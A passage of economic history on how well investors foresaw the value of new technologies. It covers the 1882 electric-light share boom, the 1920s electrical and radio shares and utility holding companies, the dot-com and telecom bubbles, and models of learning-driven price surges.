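Investors were often wrong about timing. Indiana borrowed against tax revenue that it expected within about five years, and the Northern Pacific needed settlers before its interest fell due. Borrowers with fixed payments can fail before a late success arrives, whereas shareholders can wait for it.

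Bond yields also show no sign that investors expected faster growth. Yields on the safest railroad bonds fell from over 6% in the early 1870s to under 4% by the late 1890s. Fogel's estimate of a 2.7% gain, spread over the sixty years to 1890, adds less than 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Under the Ramsey rule with θ at 1, that would raise real rates by the same amount, too little to notice in yields. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate implies nearly half a percentage point a year, which is large enough to matter, but other forces, including heavier saving and falling default risk, could have hidden the effect.

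Lenders were best at telling safe borrowers from risky ones, as they did with the states in 1834 and the railroads in 1873, but that is a different skill from picking the most profitable companies. James J. Hill extended the Great Northern to the Pacific with almost no federal land, building up local traffic along the way. The railroad kept paying dividends through the depression of the 1890s, while the Northern Pacific and Union Pacific were in receivership.

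## Electricity, radio and the stock market of the 1920s

Investors first bid up electrical shares in London in 1882, almost forty years before electricity did much for productivity. That boom ended in a crash, as did the American one of the late 1920s, when factories were already making large gains from electricity.

### The electric-light boom of 1882

Inventors had two kinds of electric light to sell in 1882. Arc lamps, in which current jumps between two carbon rods, suited streets and railway stations but were too harsh for a living room. Incandescent lamps, in which current heats a thin filament in a glass bulb, worked indoors, and Thomas Edison in the United States and Joseph Swan in Britain had only just demonstrated good ones. The Anglo-American Brush company owned the rights to a leading arc lamp everywhere outside North America. It sold regional licences to new companies, which paid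 for them by selling shares.

In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) count 39 electrical ventures that raised £2.2 million in cash from the British public in 1882. Brush and its licensees took almost half of the money. Edison had raised only about £370,000 before 1886.

Investors had paid £238,000 for Brush's shares. The market valued them at £1,721,000 on the morning of 16 May 1882 and at about £600,000 less three days later. *The Economist*, quoted in *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011), accepted that electric light was "very probably a great invention" but said this was no reason for the pioneer companies to prosper, because competition between rival systems would keep profits down. It added that railway shares had never regained their 1840s prices, although the railways had done well.

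In August Brush's directors paid out the cash from the licensees as a special dividend equal to 100% of the shares' value. In December they called on shareholders for more money to repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. By early 1884 a share on which outside investors had paid £8 sold for £1. All but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation by the end of 1885, and their shareholders recovered less than a tenth of their cash.

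Many historians have blamed the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let a local authority buy out a private supply company after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment. But the shares had begun to fall in May, and Kennedy and Delargy found that the buyouts were not ruinous. The fourteen companies that local authorities bought as going concerns before 1914 had earned their investors 11.1% a year on average. That average leaves out three companies bought from liquidators, whose shareholders got nothing, but according to *Shorting the Future?* (2020) these had raised only about 5% of the money.

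In their 2011 explanation, the pair stressed wildly inflated expectations and equipment that did not work well enough, but in later papers they stress the directors' conduct. This matters for judging foresight because investors cheated by their directors may still have been right about the technology. The price fell in May, before the special dividend, which suggests that it was too high even for an honest company.

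The crash also slowed the technology's development. For more than a decade, annual new investment in British electrical companies rarely reached a fifth of its 1882 level, so manufacturers could not pay for the experiments they needed, and American and German firms moved ahead. Gas shareholders had sold at the rumour of electric lighting, which was far too early, since the number of gas customers in Britain tripled between 1890 and 1914.

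### Why factories took so long

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow spread of electricity with that of the computer. He reported that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the later step, called unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

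Unit drive made the shafts unnecessary, so a factory no longer needed heavy walls to hold them up. Builders could put everything on one floor, and managers could place machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others. But these gains usually required a new factory, and replacing the old one did not pay while it still worked. David therefore explains the delay as a sensible choice by owners. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914.

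David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital firms used, after about thirty years in which the difference had been less than 1%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Across the private economy, productivity rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

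David and Wright attribute the productivity gains to rising wages as well as electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to other prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had to use workers more efficiently, and the new factories helped them do so.

An investor in 1882 who foresaw all this would still have had little reason to pay a high price, because at a discount rate of 5%, a pound of profit forty years away is worth 14p.

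### Share prices in the 1920s

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose from about 64 in August 1921 to a peak of 381 on 3 September 1929. By July 1932 it had fallen 89%, to 41, and it did not pass its old peak until November 1954. These figures leave out dividends, which were large. An investor who bought large companies' shares at the peak and reinvested the dividends had recovered the original investment by about the beginning of 1945. Because consumer prices had fallen, the same investor had nearly regained the original purchasing power by the end of 1936, before another crash in 1937.

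Electrical shares rose and fell more than the market average. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which controlled the main radio patents and founded the first national broadcasting network, rose from about $85 to about $420 in 1928. After a five-for-one split, they reached about $114 in 1929, equivalent to more than $570 before the split. By 1932 they sold for less than $3, a fall of about 98%, and they did not regain their peak until the 1960s. An index of utility shares fell from about 145 in September 1929 to about 10 in 1942 and did not recover until the mid-1960s.

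Share prices relative to profits show where investors expected growth. *The 1929 Stock Market* (McGrattan and Prescott, 2003) lists the end-of-August 1929 market values and the 1929 profits of the ninety companies in the main share index. The last column below uses the formula P = D/(r − g) to estimate how fast profits would have had to grow, forever, to give a buyer a 7% return. It assumes that companies paid out all their profits as dividends. Most paid out less, so the required growth rate was higher unless the retained profits themselves produced the growth.

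| Shares | Price as a multiple of yearly profits | Growth needed for a 7% return (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 railroads | 13.6 | −0.4 |
| 50 industrial companies | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| General Electric | 36.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 utilities | 33.1 | 4.0 |
| RCA | 56.4 | 5.2 |

No company can grow faster than the economy forever, and McGrattan and Prescott put the economy's trend growth at 2.6%. Buyers of RCA and the utilities must have expected either several decades of much faster growth or a return below 7%. Expecting fast growth was not foolish. Americans' spending on radios and parts rose from about $60 million in 1922 to more than $800 million in 1929, and electricity use later doubled about every ten years between the 1930s and the early 1970s.

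### How holding companies multiplied gains and losses

Electric utilities needed a lot of capital, and from the 1910s much of it came from holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Holding companies also let a few people control many utilities with little money of their own. By 1932 eight groups controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

Suppose a power company has $100 million of equipment and earns $7 million a year before interest. It raised half the $100 million from bonds paying 5% and half from shares. A holding company buys all the shares for $50 million, also raising half its money from 5% bonds. A second holding company buys the first one's shares for $25 million in the same way, so its shareholders put in only $12.5 million. The table shows the profit left for shareholders at each level after interest.

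| Power company's earnings before interest | Power company | First holding company | Second holding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 million (up 20%) | $5.9 million | $4.65 million | $4.03 million |
| $7.0 million | $4.5 million | $3.25 million | $2.63 million |
| $5.6 million (down 20%) | $3.1 million | $1.85 million | $1.23 million |
| $4.2 million (down 40%) | $1.7 million | $0.45 million | −$0.18 million |

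In a normal year the shareholders at the top earn 21% on their money, although the equipment earns only 7%. A 20% change in the power company's earnings changes theirs by 53%. If the power company's equipment gains 10% in value, the whole $10 million gain goes to them and increases their $12.5 million stake by 80%. If the equipment loses an eighth of its value, their stake is worth nothing. Many buyers had also borrowed to pay for the shares, which added another layer of debt.

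Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, built the best-known of these groups around Chicago's electricity supply. Late in 1928 he formed another company, Insull Utility Investments, to hold shares in the others. Its shares rose from about $30 in January 1929 to about $150 in August. It had borrowed from banks against its shareholdings and could not repay when their prices collapsed. It went into receivership in April 1932, as did Middle West Utilities, the holding company that owned most of Insull's utilities outside Chicago.

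Demand for electricity held up much better than utility shares. National sales fell by less than a fifth between 1929 and 1932, and households used more each year. Commonwealth Edison, which generated Chicago's power, stayed solvent. Investors in the companies at the top of Insull's group lost everything even though the business kept running, as had happened to some railroad shareholders.

### Did patents explain the boom?

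If the boom reflected real technical progress, firms with better inventions should have been worth more. Nicholas (2008) tested this in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* by comparing American companies' market values between 1910 and 1939 with their physical capital and their patents. He judged a patent's quality by whether later inventors cited it. Investors in the 1920s could not have known about those citations, so a link between them and share prices suggests that investors recognised good inventions early.

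Nicholas found such a link, and found that investors paid considerably more for patents in the 1920s than in the 1910s. He concludes that innovation was an important cause of the run-up in prices. He also found that the crash did not much change the value of patents relative to physical capital, which should have fallen if investors had suddenly realised the inventions were worthless.

Companies were inventing useful things in the 1920s. Nicholas (2004), in *Why Schumpeter was Right*, found that 21% of the patents his sample of industrial firms received that decade were cited in patents granted after 1975.

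These results are better evidence about the relative prices of companies than about the level of the market. If investors had paid 50% too much for every company in 1929, the firms with the best patents would still have been worth more than the others, and a crash that cut all prices in proportion would not have changed the value of patents relative to factories. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), a later study of more than a million patents, suggests that investors can respond to real inventions and still overpay for them.

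### Were shares too expensive in 1929?

On 22 October 1929, two days before the crash began, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Fisher Says Prices of Stocks Are Low". Irving Fisher, then the most famous American economist, supported his view by pointing to research laboratories and better management, which companies did not record as assets in their accounts. He noted that the telephone company AT&T employed 4,000 scientists. His reputation never recovered from the crash, but McGrattan and Prescott argue that he was right about stock prices.

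McGrattan and Prescott compare the value of companies' assets with what investors paid for the shares. They estimate that buildings, machines, stocks of goods and land were worth about 1.4 times a year's national output. They reduce this to 1.26 because investors had to pay tax on dividends to take profits out of a company. On their highest estimate, investors valued companies at 1.67 times national output, or 19 times profits, which is 33% more than the physical assets justified.

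To judge whether patents, research and know-how were worth the difference, McGrattan and Prescott infer their value from profits. Companies earned about 8.3% of national output a year after tax in the late 1920s. If physical assets earned 4.73%, the 1929 return on houses, farms and other property outside the corporate sector, they produced profits of about 6.7% of national output. The remaining 1.6% must have come from intangible assets. If that income is valued at the same rate of return and assumed to grow with the economy at 2.6% a year, companies were worth about 1.9 times national output, or at least 21 times profits. On this estimate, shares were a little too cheap at the peak.

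The result depends heavily on the 4.73% rate. In the same equations, a rate of about 5% gives an estimated value equal to the market price, and 5.25% gives one of about 1.5 times national output, which is below the price. At 5.9%, intangible assets would have been worth nothing. Investors usually want a higher return on shares than on houses and farms because shares are riskier, so a rate of 5% or more doesn't seem extreme. McGrattan and Prescott consider 4.73% cautious, because the safest corporate bonds yielded 4.7% and tax-free municipal bonds 4.1%. Their preferred estimate of the market's value is also lower, at 1.54 times national output, which leaves more room for error.

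Earlier studies, using other evidence, found that shares were as much as 30% too expensive. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer looked at closed-end funds, companies that only owned other companies' shares. Anybody could add up what a fund's holdings were worth, yet in the summer of 1929 investors paid far more than that for the funds. De Long and Shleifer inferred that buyers were too optimistic about shares in general. The premiums are good evidence that some investors were careless, but the people who bought funds may have been less careful than those who bought General Electric.

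Peter Rappoport and Eugene White found that in 1928 and 1929 lenders charged much higher interest on loans for buying shares than on other short-term loans, and asked for larger deposits, as they would if they feared a crash. But the Federal Reserve was also pressing banks not to lend to share buyers, which would have raised the rate anyway. White found that dividends kept pace with share prices until about the start of 1928 and then fell behind. In *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s*, he and Rappoport found that shares moved up and down together more than the companies' shared prospects could explain, and increasingly so during the boom. That fits a fashion for shares, though one in which buyers still distinguished between companies, given what Nicholas found.

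The evidence doesn't show that the average company was wildly overpriced given what investors knew in 1929. McGrattan and Prescott's defence concerns the total value of all companies, so it is much weaker for the utilities and RCA, and a price of 56 times profits needs a separate justification.

Their estimate also assumes that profits and growth would continue at the rates of the 1920s, but output fell by more than 30%. Kathryn Dominguez, Ray Fair and Matthew Shapiro later found that modern statistical methods, applied to data from the time, could not have forecast the Depression either. Investors may therefore have priced shares reasonably, even though they lost most of their money.

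### What investors foresaw

Investors recognised that electricity was important in both 1882 and 1929, and they also recognised the importance of radio. In 1929 the twenty utilities in the main index were worth slightly more than the twenty railroads, although they made less than half as much profit.

The buyers of 1882 were decades too early. Those of 1929 also misjudged the timing, but they bought after factories' productivity gains had begun. The Dow nearly doubled between the start of 1928 and its peak in 1929, late in a decade of fast productivity growth. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that productivity grew even faster in the 1930s. But the Depression kept many factories idle, so shareholders had to wait for profits that the technology could already have produced.

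Investors also misjudged how much of the gains they would be allowed to keep. The government sued RCA and its main owners under the antitrust laws in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse had to agree to give up their stakes. State commissions limited what electric utilities could charge, and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 led to most of the big holding groups being broken up. An investor who correctly predicted forty years of rising electricity use could still have overpaid for a utility because the state controlled its prices.

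Bond yields give no sign that investors expected faster growth. Long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.3% in 1922 and 3.6% in 1929, and under the gold standard lenders had little reason to expect much inflation. If θ is 1, expecting consumption per head to grow one percentage point faster should have raised the yield by the same amount. The government was repaying its war debt, which made its bonds scarcer and could have hidden some of this effect. Short-term rates are no better a guide. Goldman Sachs researchers found that the Federal Reserve's lending rate followed booms and slowdowns in the economy in the 1920s.

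Investors were best at identifying strong companies. They paid more for firms with good patents, and their favourite, RCA, went on to dominate American radio and then television. RCA's shares were still a very poor investment at their 1929 price. Nicholas found that high-technology firms as a group did not earn significantly better returns than other firms for most of the 1930s, even though they kept producing influential patents.

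## The internet boom and the overbuilding of telecom networks

RCA's shares took more than thirty years to regain their 1929 price. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the companies on the exchange where most young American technology firms listed, took fifteen years to regain its March 2000 price. The table compares it with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies in every industry.

| End of year | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
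|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 752 | 459 |
| 1995 | 1,052 | 616 |
| 1996 | 1,291 | 741 |
| 1997 | 1,570 | 970 |
| 1998 | 2,193 | 1,229 |
| 1999 | 4,069 | 1,469 |
| 2000 | 2,471 | 1,320 |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 1,148 |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 880 |

The Nasdaq peaked at a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114, and it did not close above the old peak until April 2015. After inflation, and ignoring the small dividends, a buyer at the peak did not break even until about the start of 2018. Somebody who bought at the end of 1995 and sold at the 2002 low still gained 6% before inflation.

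Pure internet companies rose and fell faster. *DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, tracks several hundred of them, a group that excludes firms such as Microsoft and Cisco. Its equally weighted index started at 100 at the end of 1997 and reached 200 in November 1998, 830 a year later and 1,030 on 1 March 2000. Two months later it was at 430, and by the end of 2000 it had lost its entire gain.

Telecom shares peaked between mid-1999 and mid-2000 and then fell for two years. WorldCom, which owned the largest internet network, traded at about $64 a share in June 1999 and was bankrupt by July 2002. The equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their value.

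Internet and telecom shares fell for different reasons. Investors had bought internet shares at high prices that sceptics found hard to push down, while telecom companies had built networks for traffic that was still many years away.

### Why sceptics did not push internet shares down

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Short sales add to the number of shares on offer, so they lower the price. If short selling is difficult, sceptics can only avoid the share, and the optimists who remain set the price.

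Few internet shares were available at first. A company going public usually sold only 15% to 20% of its shares. The founders, employees and early backers kept the rest and signed a lock-up, a promise not to sell, usually for six months. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sells 20 million of them. If enthusiasts will buy those 20 million at $50, the company's market value will be $5 billion, even if every other investor thinks the shares are worth $10.

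Ofek and Richardson found that enthusiasts held an unusually large part of internet companies. In March 2000, institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned 26% of the typical internet company and 40% of the typical company elsewhere. Ten of the largest pension funds had 2.3% of their American shares in the internet sector, about half the sector's weight in the market. But some institutions were keen, including Yale University, which had put 52% of its small portfolio of publicly reported shares into internet companies.

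New internet shares rose by 96% on average on their first day of trading. The median rise was 125% for shares with relatively few large trades, which usually come from institutions, and 27% for those with more.

Short sellers bet more heavily against internet companies than against others, but internet shares were harder to borrow. In February 2000 short sellers had borrowed and sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies. A short seller leaves a cash deposit with the lender of the shares, who pays interest on it at a lower rate when the shares are hard to borrow. The average rate was 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. The shares of almost half the internet companies were among the 10% of all shares that were hardest to borrow.

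An extra cost of one percentage point a year would hardly have deterred a short seller who expected a share to fall by 90%. The danger of shorting too early was a better reason to hold back. Anyone who sold $100 of internet shares short at the end of November 1998 would have needed about $415 to buy them back a year later.

When a lock-up expired, insiders became free to sell their shares. Ofek and Richardson found that, before the crash, a company's shares did about a third worse than other internet shares in the six months after its lock-up expired. About four insiders per company sold shares in each month after the expiry, compared with fewer than one in the month before. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had expired on almost $300 billion of internet shares, many of them in the previous few months. Ofek and Richardson think this supply helped end the boom.

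The timing fits, but insiders also sell because they don't want all their wealth in one company, and the effect of expiries vanished after March 2000. Option prices provide a more direct challenge to the role of short selling. An investor can copy a short sale by buying the right to sell a share at a fixed price and selling someone else the right to buy it at that price. If shorting is difficult, the price of this copy should differ from the share price. Ofek and Richardson found such gaps in 36% of the internet options they checked and 24% of the others. In 2006 Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz compared share and option prices from the same moments of the day and found almost no gaps. They concluded that the public could have bet against internet shares cheaply.

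If they are right, limits on short selling explain a few extreme prices but not prices across the sector. Investors would still fear betting against the sector too early, because that risk applies to options as much as to borrowed shares.

### Palm and 3Com

One of the extreme prices can be checked by arithmetic. 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

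Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, compare the share prices of Palm and 3Com. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth about $145. 3Com closed that day at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before, even though each share also carried a claim on a profitable business and more than $10 in cash and securities. At those prices, investors valued everything 3Com owned apart from Palm at minus $22 billion.

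The next day's newspapers pointed this out, but the gap lasted for months. A trader could have profited with little risk by buying 3Com and selling Palm short if there had been enough Palm shares to borrow. Brokers generally agreed not to lend them straight after the sale, and private investors' accounts were not set up for lending. Short sellers had sold 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares by mid-March, 45% by mid-April and 148% by mid-July. The figure could exceed 100% because someone who buys from a short seller can lend the same shares out again. As short sales added to the supply, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's. Borrowing Palm shares in July cost 35% a year.

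Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases since 1996 in which a parent company sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised to hand over the rest. In six of them, share prices implied a clearly negative value for the parent's other business, and all six involved technology companies.

Sceptics didn't correct Palm's price because its shares were hard to short, but that doesn't explain why anybody bought Palm when they could get the same shares for less by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler attribute this to irrational or badly informed buyers. These buyers spent about $2.5 billion, but the price they paid, multiplied by all of Palm's shares, valued the company at roughly $50 billion. The total value of a new industry's shares, the simplest measure of how much investors think a technology matters, can therefore depend on a small group of buyers.

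Another study suggests that some buyers barely looked at the businesses. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than otherwise expected. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as the others.

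### Could uncertainty justify the Nasdaq?

Uncertainty about how fast a company will grow can make its shares worth more. Under the formula P = D/(r − g), a share with a dividend (D) of $1 next year and a discount rate (r) of 8% is worth $25 if dividends are certain to grow (g) at 4% a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth either $16.67 or $50, for an average of $33.33. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is about $57. Expected growth is 4% in all three cases, but the average rises because faster growth adds more to the share's value than equally slower growth takes away.

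Pástor and Veronesi (2006), in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, apply a more careful version of this idea, in which unusually high profits last for a limited time. They calculated how uncertain investors must have been about future profitability for Nasdaq prices on 10 March 2000 to be right. Enough uncertainty can explain any price above the no-uncertainty value, so they needed a separate check. Greater uncertainty should also make prices react more strongly to news, and the uncertainty they calculated implied price swings about as large as those that occurred. This uncertainty rose sharply in the late 1990s and declined afterwards.

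On this theory, share prices should fall relative to profits as a technology's importance becomes clearer, even if the technology succeeds. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) draws the same conclusion for AI shares. In a passage quoted in Advisor.ca's *Rational exuberance*, Pástor and Veronesi write that "we don't claim that there was no 'bubble'"; they claim only that it is not obvious that there was one.

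The test based on price swings is weaker than it looks, because traders who keep changing their minds would also cause large swings. The theory also has trouble explaining the speed of the crash. Internet shares lost more than half their value in March and April 2000, and it is hard to identify news from those weeks that would have settled how profitable the internet would be.

The theory explains the prices of the Nasdaq as a whole, which included very profitable companies such as Microsoft and Intel, better than those of pure internet firms. Ofek and Richardson calculated that, to justify their share prices, internet companies would need to increase their profits several times faster than the fastest-growing 2% of American firms had over the previous forty years. Uncertainty about Palm also cannot explain why a 95% stake in it was valued at more than the company that owned the stake.

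### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce said in a paper that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, citing UUNET, WorldCom's internet business. Messages in the archive of NANOG, an association of network engineers, trace the claim to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had attributed it to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. Inktomi's data ended in 1996, according to *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999).

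The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web. But Odlyzko (2010) explains in *off-topic*, a message to the engineers' mailing list, that from 1997 UUNET's managers were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, while their listeners thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. A company can double its capacity just by buying equipment, even if nobody uses it.

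Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold in a year. The middle column of the table shows the traffic that Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated in *Growth of the Internet* for the main long-distance networks in the United States. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996. A terabyte is a million megabytes.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
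|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The ranges are wide because the government stopped running the main network in 1995 and the private companies that took over did not publish their traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore combined several indirect measures. As a rough check on total traffic, they calculated that about 20 million home accounts, each connected for 25 hours a month and receiving 5,000 bits a second, would produce roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Traffic through the public exchange points where networks met rose from about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 to 1,200 at the end of 1997, which suggested that total traffic was doubling about once a year.

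They also tested the popular belief that users would immediately fill any new capacity. In May 1998 Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to America and announced that "usage of the new capacity has been brisk", but its own statistics show that traffic rose by less than a third.

Simple arithmetic was enough to show that the claim was wrong. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million in six years. Each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, when most had modems fifty times slower and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet late in 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, was still citing the claim to financial analysts as proof that the country would run short of fibre.

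Better figures were available before the Commerce Department's paper appeared. In November 1997, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, wrote in an email posted on a Columbia University web page that traffic on the network of his employer, MCI, was growing by 100% a year. Experienced engineers elsewhere also knew that the claim was false. When Odlyzko later asked them why they had kept quiet, some said they had not wanted to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at one large network feared that if they admitted to slower growth, customers would think the network was losing market share.

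The claim also helped managers argue for bigger budgets, because it suggested that their companies were falling behind. Odlyzko worked at AT&T, where managers had been telling customers that the internet was growing tenfold a year. When he showed them that it was only doubling each year, while AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, many seemed disappointed to learn that they were gaining market share.

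### Fibre, debt and bankruptcy

According to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, belief in the claim led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. Many were counting on the same customers, as the railway promoters of 1845 had been. In June 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had about 39 million miles of optical fibre and that Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3% of the capacity was in use.

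That percentage exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench and getting permission to dig, so a sensible builder lays many more strands than it needs at first. A strand carries nothing until the owner "lights" it with lasers and other equipment, which can be bought later. But builders had also dug too many routes, and new equipment that sent dozens of colours of light down one strand was multiplying the capacity of the fibre already in the ground. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), citing *The Economist*, gives Odlyzko's estimate that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

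Revenue was a bigger problem than traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that Americans paid less than $25 billion for internet connections in 2000, compared with about $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Traffic doubled that year, but prices were falling, so WorldCom's revenue from business internet connections grew by only 56%, to $2.5 billion. At an interest rate of 10%, financing $150 billion of unneeded networks would have cost $15 billion a year, more than half of what Americans paid for internet connections.

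Telecom companies borrowed much of the money, some of it from the companies that sold them equipment, a practice known as vendor finance. Chi Onwurah, a British politician who was then an engineer at one of these suppliers, writes in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* that her employer often gave customers the money to buy its product.

Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment and sells it for $100 million to a customer that borrows the full price from the supplier. The supplier reports a $40 million profit, although it has received no outside cash. If the customer then fails and repays only $10 million, the supplier has lost $50 million. During the boom, such sales made suppliers' profits, and so their share prices, look sounder than they were.

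By 2000, Lucent had promised its customers roughly $8 billion in loans. One of them was Winstar, which connected office buildings by radio. It went bankrupt in April 2001 with debts of about $5 billion after Lucent refused to lend it more, and another company bought Winstar's business for about $42 million. Onwurah's employer also went bankrupt, some months after American Express cancelled its company cards.

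Other creditors also recovered little. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. An investor later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company, which implies that all its new shares were worth about $400 million. WorldCom's main bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares, and its shareholders received nothing. WorldCom had also overstated its profits by billions of dollars, so some of its investors had relied on false accounts as well as a wrong forecast.

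### The forecasts of 1999 in hindsight

Coffman and Odlyzko predicted in the late 1990s that data would overtake voice calls on American long-distance networks in about 2002, and it did so at around that time. Many other forecasts were much too early. If American internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have reached about 3 million terabytes a month by the end of 1999 and 37 million by the end of 2000. It reached 3 million at the end of 2010 and, according to Cisco's figures for all of North America, 37 million in about 2017.

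Even some critics of the popular claim overestimated how fast traffic would grow. According to Caslon's *Networks guide*, Larry Roberts, another of the internet's pioneers, estimated that traffic was quadrupling every year and thought it would keep doing so until 2008. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 65,000-fold in eight years, but the actual increase was closer to fiftyfold.

Forecasts of online shopping were more accurate. In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted that Americans would spend $184 billion online in 2004. The official figure for 2004 was about $70 billion, and spending did not reach $184 billion until about 2011, though the forecast and the official figures may not count quite the same purchases. At a discount rate of 10%, a seven-year delay halves the value of a stream of profits. A delay that long could explain much of the fall in the Nasdaq, but not the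 99% losses in telecoms.

Investors misjudged the size of future profits as well as their timing. Cisco, whose equipment directed much of the internet's traffic, made nearly four times as much profit in 2025 as in 2000, but its shares did not pass their March 2000 price until December 2025.

Share prices in 1999 forecast the internet's importance well but its timing poorly. They are weaker evidence of how much investors expected it to raise growth. Goldman Sachs researchers note that long-term government bond yields rose late in the boom but stayed below their 1996 level. The yield on inflation-linked bonds did rise before 2000, but the Federal Reserve's rate increases could partly explain that. Between 1996 and 2005, a period that includes both the boom and the crash, American company profits and the S&P 500 grew only modestly faster than the economy.

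Picking the firms that would profit was harder still. Even investors who bought Amazon shares at their 1999 price later made money, but Google was not yet on the stock market. Many investors thought they could avoid the problem by buying shares in the companies that built the infrastructure. In an investor presentation, Onwurah's employer showed the mountains of the California gold rush and advised selling shovels instead of looking for gold.

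## Why prices overshoot when the technology is real

The Nasdaq crashed in 2000, although the internet later became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped. Railway, electrical and radio shares had followed a similar course. Some economists think such prices can be correct given what investors know at the time. Others think buyers pay more than the dividends are worth because they expect to resell, or that optimists set the price because sceptics cannot bet against the shares. These explanations imply different patterns in risk, dividends and trading, so economists can use historical evidence to help choose between them.

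### Learning about a new technology

Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which prices surge and collapse although nobody makes a mistake. In the model, a new technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Converting the whole economy at once would be too risky, so a few small firms try the technology while everybody else watches their results. If the results are good enough, the rest of the economy adopts it and cannot go back.

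While only a few firms use the technology, uncertainty about their growth raises the value of their shares, as it may have done for the Nasdaq. Suppose a firm would be worth £100 if it grew at the normal rate, but for the next 25 years it will grow either four percentage points faster or four points slower, with equal chances. It is worth £267 in the first case and £36 in the second, an average of £151. Investors with only a sliver of their wealth in the firm need no extra return for this risk, so they will pay about £151.

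The same uncertainty lowers the price once everybody depends on the technology. Suppose the whole economy has adopted it, so that everyone's wealth will end up at either 267% or 36% of normal. The share now pays well only when everybody is rich and an extra pound matters little. How much this lowers the price depends on risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risking their wealth, which Pástor and Veronesi set at 4. An extra pound is then worth about 3,000 times as much in the poor outcome as in the rich one, and the share's price falls to about £36.

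A technology that succeeds moves the economy gradually from the first situation to the second. Good results raise the pioneers' expected profits, which pushes their shares up. Good results also make it more likely that everybody will adopt the technology, which raises the discount rate and pushes the shares down. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second later outweighs it, and prices reach their lowest point when adoption becomes certain. Adoption brings the pioneers no new profits, because they already use the technology. With the model's baseline numbers, uncertainty adds about 73% to a pioneer's value at the start and removes about 75% if adoption follows eight years later.

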